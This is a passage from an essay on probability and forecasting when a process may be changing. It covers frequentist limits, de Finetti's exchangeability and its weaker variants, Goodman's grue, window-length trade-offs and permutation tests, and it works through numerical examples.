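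People who agree on a trend must still decide what form it takes. If the probability jumps between blocks, it is 0.70 throughout the sixth block. If it climbs by 0.005 with every trial, it is about 0.65 on trial 101, and 0.70 is only the average for the block. A linear trend also can't continue indefinitely, since it would put the probability at 1.10 in the tenth block. Statisticians often avoid this by fitting a line to the logarithm of the odds, which can rise forever without taking the probability above 1. That line gives about 0.71 for the sixth block, close to the original 0.70, and 0.93 for the tenth.

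The trend and the cycle can fit the record equally well. Suppose two people had both expected probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the five blocks, one because of a trend and the other because of a cycle. Both gave the record the same probability, about 73 times what it would be with a constant probability of 0.4. The results are therefore evidence for either opinion against constancy, but they can't favor one opinion over the other, because the two people disagree only about future trials.

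### Series with no limiting frequency

Even for a frequentist, a longer record may not settle the question, because in some series the frequency never approaches a limit. One example is a series of one success, two failures, four successes, eight failures and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of every run of failures, the frequency of success is exactly 1/3 (1 in 3, 5 in 15, 21 in 63). At the end of later runs of successes, it is slightly above 2/3 (21 in 31, 85 in 127). The frequency keeps swinging between these values, and each swing takes twice as long as the last. Someone who used the frequency after 127 trials as a forecast would give success a probability of 0.67, but the next 128 trials would all be failures.

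In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (2023), Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson extend von Mises's theory to series like this one. They argue that no finite amount of data can refute the assumption that frequencies converge, and they cite experimental evidence of frequencies that kept fluctuating over very long periods. They replace the single limit with all the *cluster points*, the values that the running frequency comes arbitrarily close to again and again. For the doubling runs, these fill the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, and its ends serve as a lower and an upper probability. Someone betting by them would buy a ticket that pays 1 euro on success for up to 33 cents and sell one for 67 cents or more.

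This answers the complaint that a frequentist has nothing to say when there is no limit. It doesn't help with forecasting from a record, because the cluster points, like a limit, don't depend on any finite record. Fröhlich and colleagues also prove that a series can have a set of cluster points chosen in advance, and they say they consider only the idealised case of infinite data. Their interval is also of little use to someone who has noticed the doubling and trusts it to continue, since that person can predict every trial.

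When infant mortality is falling, its limiting frequency is useless to an insurer. In 1933 de Finetti considered how frequentists might restrict their series to exclude such cases. They could insist on events "of the same nature", but he thought this was vaguer than the ordinary notion of probability. They could treat each year's births as a separate collective, but each year has only finitely many births, so they would have to imagine infinitely many more and put them in a suitable order. The only option left was to require the same probability in every trial. De Finetti thought this would destroy the theory by bringing back the single-trial probability that the limit was supposed to replace.

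More recent defences of frequentism rely less on the limit. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), an outcome has probability p if its frequency in long finite series typically lies within a small tolerance of p. In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Steeger (2024) accepts that Hájek's arguments rule out endless series as idealisations, meaning separate models that resemble the real trials. But he maintains that they can still be approximations, meaning inexact descriptions of the trials themselves. Both proposals seem reasonable for a coin, where hardly anyone doubts that the tosses form a single series. With the five blocks, someone first has to decide which trials form the series. The frequency is exactly 0.4 over all 100 trials and exactly 0.6 over the last 20, and neither proposal gives a reason to project one figure instead of the other.

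### What the repairs hold constant

Statisticians who suspect a change adjust the record, most often by using only recent trials, fitting a trend, working with differences or looking for a date when conditions changed. These methods all work well in some circumstances, but they all assume that something stays constant.

A forecaster who uses a *window* of recent trials assumes that the chance of success was constant within the window and will be the same on the next trial. The forecast depends on the length of the window. The rule of succession gives 0.59 when the window is the last block, and 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 when it is the last two, three, four and five blocks.

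Forecasting from a trend assumes that the chance changes from block to block according to a fixed formula. If x is the block number, the straight line 0.1 + 0.1x fits the first five frequencies exactly. Adding the term c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) keeps this fit, because the term is zero for each of those blocks, but it changes the forecast for the sixth from 0.7 to 0.7 + 120c. The forecast is 0.82 if c = 0.001 and 0.22 if c = −0.004.

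*Differencing* means replacing each figure with its change from the previous one. Across the five blocks, the number of successes rises by 2 each time. A forecaster who expects the average change to continue predicts 14 successes in the sixth block, a success rate of 0.70. One who thinks that changes average zero in the long run, and that the four rises were luck, predicts 12, or 0.60. Both treat the changes as stationary, although the figures are not. If the changes do not seem stationary either, a forecaster can difference them again, but must then assume that the new differences are stationary.

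A *change point* is a trial at which the chance jumps from one constant value to another. If the chance jumped after the second block, the relevant record is 30 successes in 60 trials and the forecast is 0.50. If it jumped after the fourth, the forecast is 0.59. Besides locating past jumps, the forecaster has to either assume that there will be no jump before the next trial or give one a probability.

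Even ordinary repeated experiments depend on a judgement of this kind. Fröhlich and colleagues observe that conditions are never identical from one trial to the next. When experimenters call them identical, they mean they have kept constant all the factors they judged relevant.

### The length of a window

The choice of a window, meaning how many recent trials to count, is a clear example of what a forecaster has to add to the record. Suppose that trials are independent, that the chance of success rises by d with each trial, and that a forecaster uses the frequency of success in the last k trials as the probability of success on the next. Increasing k reduces one of the forecast's two errors and increases the other.

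One is luck. If v is the variance of a single trial, the frequency in k trials has variance v/k, which is smaller for longer windows. The other is lag. The trials in the window are on average about k/2 trials old, so the frequency is too low by about dk/2. The expected squared error is therefore roughly

v/k + d²k²/4.

This is smallest where its derivative, −v/k² + d²k/2, is zero, so the best window k is roughly the cube root of 2v/d².

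For a yes-or-no trial, v is the chance of success times the chance of failure, which is at most 0.25. With v = 0.25, the best window is about 79 trials if d = 0.001 and about 27 if d = 0.005. The next table gives the typical error of each window, which is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Window | Typical error if d = 0.001 | Typical error if d = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 trials | 0.10 | 0.12 |
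| 79 trials | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The longer window is better if the process drifts slowly and much worse if it drifts quickly, so choosing between the longer and shorter windows requires a judgment about how fast the process drifts.

The forecaster could try to estimate the drift from the record. The five blocks rise by 0.10 every 20 trials, so the estimate is 0.005 per trial. With only 100 trials, its standard error is 0.0017. For drifts within two standard errors of the estimate, the best window ranges from about 19 to 60 trials. The estimate also assumes that the drift was steady throughout. A forecaster who believed that would do slightly better to extend a straight line to the next trial instead of using a window, which would reduce the typical error from about 0.12 to about 0.10.

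Some methods choose a window without an estimate of the drift. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) first show that if the average can move by at most d per period, the best window is proportional to d to the power −2/3, which matches the cube root of 2v/d² above. They then give a procedure for when d is unknown. It compares the average in each window with the averages in all the shorter ones, and counts a gap as evidence of drift only if it is too large to attribute to chance. It then selects the window with the smallest sum of apparent drift and allowance for chance. They prove that this does as well as knowing the drift, up to constant and logarithmic factors. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) contains a similar guarantee, with an error within a constant factor of the best available bound.

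These results greatly reduce what a forecaster needs to know, but the record alone is not enough. The guarantee of Han and colleagues requires independent observations and applies only to the average in the latest period, so a forecaster who uses it still has to assume that the next period will be like the latest.

The allowances for luck can also be too wide to be useful when records are short. With a 90 per cent guarantee, the allowance is about 0.44 for all 100 trials in the five blocks and well over 1 for the last 20. The frequencies in these two sets of trials differ by only 0.20, so the procedure detects no drift, selects the whole record and returns 0.40. It would do the same even if the chance had risen from 0.2 to 0.6.

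*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports the same trade-off in an experiment with a neural network that detects unusual items in a data stream. After a change in the data, a network trained on the most recent 2,000 items adapted more slowly than one trained on the most recent 100, but eventually performed better. The final design combined windows of 1,000 to 3,000 items. A long window can only perform better in this way if the new conditions last long enough to fill it, and nobody can tell from the data whether they will when the change occurs.

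### Grue emeralds

All these methods look for something that has stayed the same, but whether it has can depend on how people describe it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) by inventing the word *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Suppose the date is tomorrow. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People who expect the green pattern to continue will predict that emeralds first examined from tomorrow on will be green, while those who expect the grue pattern to continue will predict that they will be blue.

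The same trick works with frequencies. Call a result a *swuccess* if it is a success in the first 100 trials or a failure in any later trial. The record of five blocks contains 40 successes, and therefore 40 swuccesses. Someone who regards successes as exchangeable gives success on trial 101 a probability of 41/102, or 0.40. Someone who regards swuccesses as exchangeable applies the same rule and gives a swuccess a probability of 41/102, so their probability of success is 61/102, or 0.60. Each sees the other as expecting a sudden change after trial 100, because a constant probability of success means a changing probability of swuccess, and vice versa.

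More natural descriptions can conflict too. Suppose that the river rises above five metres in one year in ten throughout a century, but overflows less often in the second half because the town has raised its banks. Whether flooding has been stable depends on whether a flood means water above five metres or water over the banks.

De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, complained that statisticians conceal such choices when they call single events "trials" of some general kind. The shared name makes it seem natural to give the events the same probability, and their differences become easy to overlook. He also warned against treating a uniform mixing distribution as neutral, because any distribution is uniform on some scale. A uniform distribution over the constant probability θ puts half its weight on values of θ below 0.5, but a uniform distribution over θ² puts only a quarter of its weight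 on those values.

### Simplicity and causes

Hardly anyone would bet on a blue emerald, so people do have ways of choosing between descriptions. One suggestion is that they prefer simple ones, and that "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. If *bleen* means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

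The reply is correct about definitions but seems to miss a practical difference. People need to know the date to sort emeralds into grue and bleen, but not to sort them by colour. This is a good reason to find "green" more useful, but it is a reason to expect green emeralds only if properties that people can detect without knowing the date tend to persist. Goodman's own solution, to favour words with a long history of use in predictions, also relies on a link between past and future.

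Simplicity helps less with the five blocks, where none of the descriptions is as odd as "grue". A constant probability takes one number to describe, a straight line takes two and a five-block cycle takes five. A forecaster who considered only simplicity would choose the constant. One who also wanted a close fit would choose the line, which matches all five frequencies exactly.

Suppose that each block is the 20 customers who entered a shop on one day, from Monday to Friday, and that a success is a sale. The shop is closed at weekends, so the next block is a Monday, and the cycle's forecast of 0.23 looks much better than the line's 0.70. If the blocks are instead batches of parts from a machine whose cutting tool is wearing out, and a success is a defective part, the line's forecast is more convincing. But if a mechanic replaces the tool before the sixth batch, a forecast near the first batch's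 0.20 is more plausible.

In these cases people choose between the forecasts by what they know about causes, which is a much better guide than simplicity. De Finetti took a similar example from Dennis Lindley, in which travellers worry that snow will block a mountain pass, as it has in the past. A friend tells them that the local authority has since taken steps to keep the pass clear. They lower their probability that it will be blocked, even though they have no new observations of snow there, because they have learned why the old observations may no longer apply.

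This is a strong objection to the view that all coherent forecasts are equally sensible. It does not show that the record alone is enough to fix a probability, because the list of successes and failures does not include the shop's opening days, the worn tool or the local authority's measures. Causal knowledge also tends to settle the direction of a change more easily than its size. Knowing that the tool is wearing out is a reason to expect more defects in the sixth batch, but it does not settle whether the probability should be 0.65 or 0.80.

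People learn about causes partly from other records, such as how quickly earlier tools wore out. To apply those records to this tool, they must judge that it is like the earlier ones in the relevant respects. De Finetti can accept this, since on his view people always start from opinions they already hold. But someone who wants to base every forecast on frequencies alone has a serious problem, because each record they use to justify relying on another needs its own justification.

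### Non-stationarity without chances

The repairs are all stated in terms of a chance that drifts or jumps. De Finetti denied that chances exist, so he needed another way to say that a process is non-stationary. He had already replaced the unknown constant probability with exchangeability, and in his 1951 paper he treated independence, too, as relative to a person's opinion.

Likewise, a person's opinion is stationary if the probability they give to any pattern of results does not depend on when the pattern begins. A resident who expects loggers to clear the hills during the century might have a non-stationary opinion. Before seeing any results, they might give floods in two successive years a probability of 0.01 at the start of the century and 0.04 at the end.

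Someone can change their forecast and still have a stationary opinion. For example, a person with a uniform mixing distribution raises their probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.667 after seeing seven heads in ten tosses. Their opinion is stationary because, before the tosses began, they gave each pattern of results a probability that didn't depend on when it occurred.

A person can also hold a stationary opinion about a process they expect to vary. Suppose two people agree that a series follows the five-block cycle, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and differ only in what they know about its starting point. One knows that the first trial opens the block with probability 0.2, so this person's opinion is non-stationary. The other doesn't know where in the cycle the series begins and gives each of the 100 positions equal weight. For this second person, every trial has an initial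 probability of 0.4 and shifting the series changes no joint probability, so the opinion is stationary.

Physical conditions can change whatever anyone thinks, and so can frequencies from one block to the next. An example in De Finetti's 1974 paper helps separate these changes from changes in a supposed chance. Demographers once explained mortality tables by imagining that the Fates draw a ball for each person every year from an urn in which the share of black balls, which mean death, increases with age. If such an urn existed, someone could count its balls, so the share and its increase would both be facts. The "unknown constant probability" in Pólya's urn, by contrast, is not the share of anything the urn contains at the start. De Finetti called it "mythical", a fiction useful in calculations. On his view, the loss of forest is a physical fact, like the contents of an urn, but a drifting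 chance of floods is mythical in the same sense as Pólya's constant probability.

Frequentists have similar difficulty explaining what changes. Fröhlich and colleagues object to simply conceding that a probability "might vary over time", because this leaves unclear what such a probability would be. To say that the chance of success on trial 101 is 0.65, a frequentist has to place that trial in a series of others with the same chance. If the chance changes with every trial, the record contains no such series.

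## Weaker symmetries for ordered and changing sequences

In his 1937 lectures, de Finetti treated exchangeability, under which order is irrelevant, as the simplest case and suggested a similar analysis for series in which one result influences the next. Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002), in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, trace a theorem on such series back to those remarks. In 1938 he published *Sur la condition d'équivalence partielle* ("On the condition of partial exchangeability"), about trials that are similar but not interchangeable. Both ideas weaken exchangeability but keep enough of it for a person to learn from past results.

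### Trials of different kinds

The 1938 paper, which *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) quotes in English, starts with two coins. If they look exactly alike, a person may judge all the tosses exchangeable, whichever coin they come from. If the coins are completely different, the person may treat the tosses as two separate exchangeable series and ignore one when forecasting the other. If the coins look almost alike, tosses of one will still affect forecasts for the other, but less directly. De Finetti also mentioned that the two kinds of toss could come from one coin, tossed by two people or at different temperatures and air pressures.

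An opinion is *partially exchangeable* if the probability of a record depends only on the number of successes among the trials of each kind. With 100 trials of one kind and 10 of another, a person needs 1,110 numbers to specify such an opinion. A fully exchangeable opinion would take 110 numbers, and an opinion with no symmetry would take about 10³³.

The representation theorem extends to this case. Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives de Finetti's version for two kinds, such as men and women. The probability of a record with s successes in n trials of the first kind and t successes in m trials of the second is

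P(record) = ∫∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ θᵗ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵗ dμ(p, θ).

Here p and θ are the success rates of the two kinds, and μ spreads a total weight of 1 over all possible pairs of rates. If someone thinks the coins are identical, all the weight is on pairs with p = θ, and if they think the coins are unrelated, the two rates are independent under μ. Most of the interesting opinions fall between these two, and coherence allows all of them.

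### Before and after a policy change

Trials before and after a change can be two kinds in this sense. Suppose a clinic reminded patients of appointments by letter, and 80 of the last 100 attended. It has just switched to text messages. The manager assigns probability w to the switch making no difference, in which case both kinds of trial share one success rate, with a uniform mixing distribution. Otherwise, the manager treats the two rates as independent, each with a uniform distribution.

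If the rate is shared, the rule of succession gives the first patient who receives a text a probability of 81/102, or 0.794, of attending. If the rates are independent, the old record is irrelevant and the probability is 1/2. The manager's forecast is therefore

w × 81/102 + (1 − w) × 1/2,

which is 0.76 if w = 0.9 and 0.56 if w = 0.2.

The old record cannot help the manager choose w. If the rate is shared, the probability of the old record is the average of θ⁸⁰(1 − θ)²⁰ over a uniform distribution, which is 80! × 20!/101!. If the rates are independent, the old rate still has a uniform distribution, so the probability of the old record is the same. Call it L. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a shared rate after the old record is

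wL / (wL + (1 − w)L) = w.

The same cancellation occurs for any old record, however long. If a million patients had received letters and 80 per cent had attended, the two forecasts would be 0.77 and 0.56, no closer together than before.

The result depends on the manager having the same opinion about the old rate under both hypotheses. A manager who thinks that texts make a difference mainly at clinics with poor attendance would take 80 attendances in 100 as evidence that the switch won't matter here. But the old record is evidence for that manager only because they already had an opinion linking the old rate to the effect of the switch.

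New trials do change w, because the two hypotheses predict them differently. The next table shows two possible results for the first ten patients who receive texts.

| Attendance among new patients | Probability of a shared rate, starting from w = 0.9 | Next forecast | Probability of a shared rate, starting from w = 0.2 | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
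| 8 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.004 | 0.34 |

Ten results are enough to bring the forecasts close together. This helps a clinic, which can wait a week for them, but not someone who has to decide before the first new trial.

The manager may have evidence about w from elsewhere. Suppose that ten other large clinics made the same switch and attendance stayed about the same at nine of them. If the manager judges the eleven switches exchangeable, with a uniform mixing distribution, the probability that this one makes no difference is 10/12, and the forecast for the first patient is 0.75. Statisticians call such models hierarchical because they treat both the groups and the trials within each group as exchangeable. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* gives the example of hospitals that all use the same treatment, where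 the hospitals' names carry no information. If each hospital uses a different dose, the labels do matter, and it is reasonable to expect similar success rates at hospitals with similar doses. The manager must likewise decide whether the other ten clinics are like this one.

The all-or-nothing choice between a shared rate and unrelated rates is also rather crude, since most policy changes probably make a small difference. Diaconis reports that, for two kinds that are almost exchangeable, de Finetti suggested weighting each pair of rates p and θ in proportion to e^(−A(p − θ)²), which favours similar rates more strongly as A increases. With the clinic's old record, the forecast for the first new patient is 0.50 if A = 0, about 0.66 if A = 5 and about 0.79 if A = 50. An opinion of this form is more plausible than the manager's, but someone still has to choose A.

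### When the previous outcome matters

In a series such as daily weather, the relevant difference between trials may be what happened just before them. In a *Markov chain*, the probability of the next outcome depends only on the present one, and these transition probabilities stay the same over time. The weather in the first section's example formed a Markov chain in which each day repeated the previous day's weather with probability 0.8.

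A person who doesn't know the transition probabilities can still judge some records equally probable by symmetry. An opinion is *Markov exchangeable* if the probability of a record depends only on its first outcome and on how often each outcome follows each outcome, including itself. With D for a dry day and W for a wet day, the records DDWDWW and DWWDDW must then have the same probability, because both start with D and contain one DD, two DWs, one WD and one WW. The record DDDWWW also has three wet days, but its transition counts differ, so its probability may differ too.

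Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved the corresponding representation theorem. Suppose a person is certain that the series will return to its first outcome infinitely often, a condition called *recurrence*. Then the person's opinion is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a weighted average of Markov chains. For two outcomes, the weights are over pairs of transition probabilities, one for what follows a dry day and one for what follows a wet day. (Diaconis and Freedman call the condition partial exchangeability, which is confusing, because de Finetti had used that name for the two coins.)

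An example shows why the theorem needs recurrence. Suppose someone is certain that a machine will pass exactly two daily inspections and then fail every one after that. No other record has the same start and transitions, so the opinion is Markov exchangeable. But in a Markov chain where a pass follows a pass with probability a, the record pass, pass, fail has probability a(1 − a), which is at most 1/4. Averaging such chains can't raise the probability above 1/4, whereas this person gives the record probability 1.

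Accounts differ on whether de Finetti noticed the problem. Fortini and colleagues report that his 1959 conjecture assumed that every outcome recurs, while Halberstam and Hutchcroft (2024), in *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes*, say that he omitted this condition and so suggested an incorrect version. Halberstam and Hutchcroft also prove Diaconis and Freedman's conjecture about what happens when recurrence fails. If a process visits each of its possible outcomes only finitely often, each component of the average has a fixed first outcome and fixed transition counts, and there is at most one Markov exchangeable process for each such choice. The machine is a mixed case because its first stage has fixed transition counts and is followed by a recurrent chain in which it always fails.

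Recurrence is a serious restriction for a process that may change. It excludes any change that permanently stops the first outcome from happening again, such as a dam that ends flooding on a river whose record begins with a flood.

Fortini and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that de Finetti had proposed, which connects Markov chains to his two coins. The theorem uses a list, for each outcome, of what came immediately after its first occurrence, its second and so on. A person's opinion is an average of recurrent Markov chains if and only if these lists are partially exchangeable, meaning that rearranging the results within any list does not change the probability. This version needs no separate condition of recurrence. Fortini and colleagues explain that it suits someone who thinks the previous outcome is a relevant feature of a trial and that, once the trials are sorted by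 it, their dates no longer matter. The machine does not meet the condition, because the list of what follows a pass is always "pass, fail" and never "fail, pass".

Sorting the trials in this way can change a forecast considerably. Suppose that 20 tosses have alternated HTHT...HT. Someone with a fully exchangeable opinion and a uniform mixing distribution counts 10 heads in 20 tosses and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 11/22, or 1/2. Someone with a Markov exchangeable opinion looks only at what followed earlier tails, because the last toss was tails. The first nine tails were all followed by heads, and the tenth has no successor. With independent uniform distributions over the two transition probabilities, this person gives heads a probability of (9 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 10/11, or about 0.91.

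The method finds only the patterns it allows for. If the 20 tosses had been HHTT repeated five times, tails would have been followed by tails five times and by heads four times. The same person would then give heads a probability of 5/11, even though heads comes next in the pattern. Sorting by the last two outcomes solves this. Heads followed all four earlier pairs of tails, so the forecast becomes 5/6. But somebody has to decide how far back to look. Looking back k tosses produces 2ᵏ different histories, each with its own list. At ten tosses there are 1,024 lists, and few records are long enough to fill them.

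None of this helps if the transition probabilities are changing. A resident who thinks that logging has made a flood more likely after a wet winter would consider the dates of the wet winters relevant.

### Stationary opinions

Stationarity is a weaker assumption than exchangeability. It allows the past to influence the future in any way, provided that the joint probabilities don't depend on the date. Von Rohrscheidt (2017), in *Bayesian Inference for Stationary Data on Finite State Spaces*, describes it as the minimum a statistician should require of data collected over time. If the process changes, the statistician has to include the change as prior knowledge, which is often unavailable.

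Stationary opinions have their own representation theorem, the *ergodic decomposition*. A stationary process is *ergodic* if, with probability 1, the long-run frequency of every finite pattern equals a value fixed in advance. Independent tosses of a coin with a known bias are ergodic, because the frequency of heads is certain to approach the bias. Strict alternation with an unknown starting side is also ergodic, because heads will come up half the time whichever side comes first. The trickster's coin that always lands the same way is stationary but not ergodic, because the observer doesn't know whether the frequency of heads will be 0 or 1.

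The theorem states that every stationary opinion P is a weighted average of ergodic processes Q, with a unique set of weights Π:

P(A) = ∫ Q(A) dΠ(Q),

for any event A. For the trickster's coin, Π puts half the weight on "always heads" and half on "always tails". For an exchangeable opinion, all the weight is on processes with independent trials and a constant probability, so de Finetti's theorem is the special case in which a person makes a much stronger judgement.

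The weaker judgement, stationarity, leaves too many processes to choose from. For any record of n yes-or-no trials and any number q strictly between 0 and 1, we can define a process that tosses a fair coin for each trial unless the last n outcomes match the record exactly, when the next trial succeeds with probability q. Every pattern of n outcomes can eventually lead to every other, so the long-run frequencies of the patterns are fixed, and the process is stationary and ergodic if its first n outcomes are drawn with those frequencies. It also gives the record a positive probability. Someone who holds this opinion and has seen the record will forecast success on the next trial with probability q. So for any record and nearly any forecast, some stationary opinion yields that forecast, just as some coherent opinion did.

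Such a process is contrived, and for a record of 100 trials it would behave like a fair coin for an extremely long time between exceptions. Most people would give it almost no weight, but they would need some reason besides stationarity to do so.

More ordinary stationary processes are hard to tell apart as well. A person can learn from experience what follows a particular seven-year run of floods and dry years only if they have seen that run before. There are 128 possible runs of that length, but a century contains only 94 overlapping runs. Von Rohrscheidt calls the class of possible processes "overwhelmingly large" and points out that a person has to learn the structure of the data from a single series. He cites a theorem showing that learning succeeds in the long run under suitable conditions, but finds it striking that such a deep result has not been applied in very general models.

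Stationarity is therefore not enough to determine a forecast. For some purposes it is also too strong an assumption, because it excludes the opinion of anyone who expected, before seeing the record, that floods would become more common.

### Trends and what remains after them

People who expect a trend can often judge something other than the observed values exchangeable, usually the *residuals*, which are the differences between those values and the trend. In an invented example, a resident believes that silt raises the river's annual peak by an average of 2 centimetres a year, starting from 302 centimetres in the first year. The river floods above 340 centimetres.

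| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level (cm) | 314 | 284 | 311 | 300 | 341 | 297 | 317 | 305 | 340 | 301 |
| Trend (cm) | 302 | 304 | 306 | 308 | 310 | 312 | 314 | 316 | 318 | 320 |
| Residual (cm) | +12 | −20 | +5 | −8 | +31 | −15 | +3 | −11 | +22 | −19 |

The river flooded once, in year 5. Someone who judges the levels themselves exchangeable and bases forecasts on past frequencies will give a flood in any future year a probability of about 0.1. The resident judges the residuals exchangeable instead. In year 11 the trend reaches 322 centimetres, so a flood requires a residual above +18. Two of the ten residuals were that high, which suggests a probability of about 0.2. In year 21 the trend reaches 342 centimetres, so any residual above −2 will cause a flood. Five of the ten residuals were above −2, so the probability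 rises to about 0.5.

The resident has learned from frequencies in the way de Finetti described, but only after subtracting a trend that did not come from them. A least-squares line through these ten levels rises by about 1.5 centimetres a year, with a standard error of about 2, so the record alone is also compatible with no trend. The resident bases the trend on what they know about silt. They must also judge that the river varies around the trend as much as it always did. If logging makes the levels more erratic, recent residuals will tend to be larger than old ones, and the order of the residuals will matter.

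For yes-or-no trials, subtracting a changing success probability from each outcome cannot leave exchangeable residuals, because the residuals' possible values change. If success has probability 0.2, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability is 0.8 or −0.2. If the probability later rises to 0.6, the residual is 0.4 or −0.6. The forecaster can instead make each trial's success probability depend on its date through a formula with a few unknown numbers, as with the straight line through the log-odds of the five blocks. Given those numbers, the trials are independent, and the forecaster learns about the numbers from the whole record.

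This is still partial exchangeability, but each date may be a separate kind with only one trial. De Finetti saw in 1938 that when there are unlimited kinds, a forecast will usually concern one that nobody has observed, so all the information about it is indirect, as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* explains. Past observations then affect the forecast only through the formula that connects the dates.

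### An opinion with no symmetry

Each judgement so far has assumed that some rearrangement or shift of the record makes no difference. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (February 2025) that a reasonable person's opinion should have none of these symmetries. After HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT, he thinks heads is more likely than tails because the series may well keep alternating, but after THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT he sees no reason to favour either. Both records contain ten heads and ten tails, so anyone with an exchangeable opinion must make the same forecast after both.

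Markov exchangeability would handle this example, but Schwarz argues more generally that someone who knows nothing else about a series should consider that it might come from a stable chance process, a Markov chain or a fixed pattern. In his view, an opinion that combines all these possibilities will not be exchangeable, partially exchangeable, Markov exchangeable or stationary.

Schwarz then suggests a reply on de Finetti's behalf. Suppose the person takes seriously only a finite list of fixed patterns, such as strict alternation. Their whole opinion may have no symmetry, but if they set those patterns aside, the rest can still be an average of independent, constant-probability opinions. Schwarz worries that the rest isn't strictly exchangeable, because it excludes some rearrangements and not others. This worry seems unnecessary. If the mixing distribution is uniform, each excluded infinite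 sequence already has probability 0, so excluding finitely many doesn't change any probabilities.

The calculation is short. Suppose a person gives strict alternation a probability of 1 per cent, half for starting with heads and half for starting with tails. The other 99 per cent goes to an exchangeable opinion with a uniform mixing distribution. If the series alternates from heads, the 20 tosses were certain to come out as they did. On the exchangeable opinion, their probability was 10! × 10!/21!, or about 1 in 3.9 million. The probability of alternation after the tosses is therefore

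0.005 / (0.005 + 0.99/3,879,876) ≈ 0.99995.

Adding half of the remainder brings the probability of heads on the next toss to about 0.99997. The next table compares this mixture with the two earlier opinions after shorter alternating records.

| Alternating tosses so far | Exchangeable | Markov exchangeable | Mixture with 1% on alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
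| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99997 |

The person who includes the pattern learns it much faster than the person who estimates transition probabilities, but also gives it up sooner. If the next toss lands tails, strict alternation is ruled out, and the person returns to the exchangeable forecast of 11/23 for heads on the toss after that. The forecast also depends on the initial weight given to alternation. If that weight were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the forecast for heads after 20 tosses would be only about 0.83, and with no weight it would be 0.50.

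Schwarz also considers adding Markov chains to the mixture. He notes that independent tosses are technically a special case of a Markov chain, but an opinion spread evenly over transition probabilities would give that case probability 0, so a person has to include it separately. Suppose someone puts 0.1 per cent on Markov chains, with an even spread over transition probabilities and either side equally likely to come first, and the rest on the exchangeable opinion. The 20 alternating tosses raise the probability of the Markov chains to about 95 per cent, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.89.

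The reply works, and it does little damage to de Finetti's theory as an account of how people learn. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that he never treated exchangeability or any other symmetry as a requirement of rationality. His 1938 paper, quoted in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021), also calls full exchangeability a "limiting case" of analogy between trials. Schwarz's objection is more damaging to those who use the symmetries to answer the separate question of what people mean by chance.

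A person has to choose the mixture's components. Another fixed pattern, which alternates for 20 tosses and then lands tails for ever, fits the record as well as strict alternation does. Someone who had given the two patterns equal weight would now give heads a probability of 0.50 on the next toss. Schwarz would answer that simple patterns deserve much more weight than complicated ones, and most people would agree. If the person had thought strict alternation a hundred times as probable as the pattern that stops, the forecast for heads would be about 0.99. But the 20 tosses would not have changed that hundred-to-one ratio.

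## Whether data can show that a process is changing

A critic of de Finetti could reply that the stability of a process is a matter of fact that data can test. The town could rely on the old frequency if the river's record passed the test, and would need a new forecast if it failed. Exchangeability would then be an ordinary hypothesis that data can refute, regardless of anyone's opinion. Statisticians do have such tests, and the best of them require very few assumptions.

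### Shuffling the record

A *permutation test* follows from the definition of exchangeability. If order makes no difference, every arrangement of the same results is equally probable, so a tester can shuffle the record many times and count how often a shuffled record shows as strong a pattern as the real one.

Split into five blocks of 20, the 100 trials have 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 successes. The tester can check for a rising trend by adding up the block number of each success, which gives (4 × 1) + (6 × 2) + (8 × 3) + (10 × 4) + (12 × 5) = 140. When the record is shuffled at random, this total averages 120 and reaches 140 only about once in 400 shuffles. Anyone who judged the trials exchangeable must therefore have thought such a steep rise very improbable, given 40 successes, whatever their mixing distribution.

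The tester has to choose a pattern before seeing the record, and the test detects only that pattern. With blocks of 12, 6, 4, 6 and 12 successes, the total is exactly 120, so the trend test detects no change, although the outer blocks have three times as many successes as the middle one. If a single test has a 5 per cent probability of a false alarm, repeating it yearly as results arrive makes the probability of at least one false alarm in a hundred repetitions much higher.

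### Betting against exchangeability

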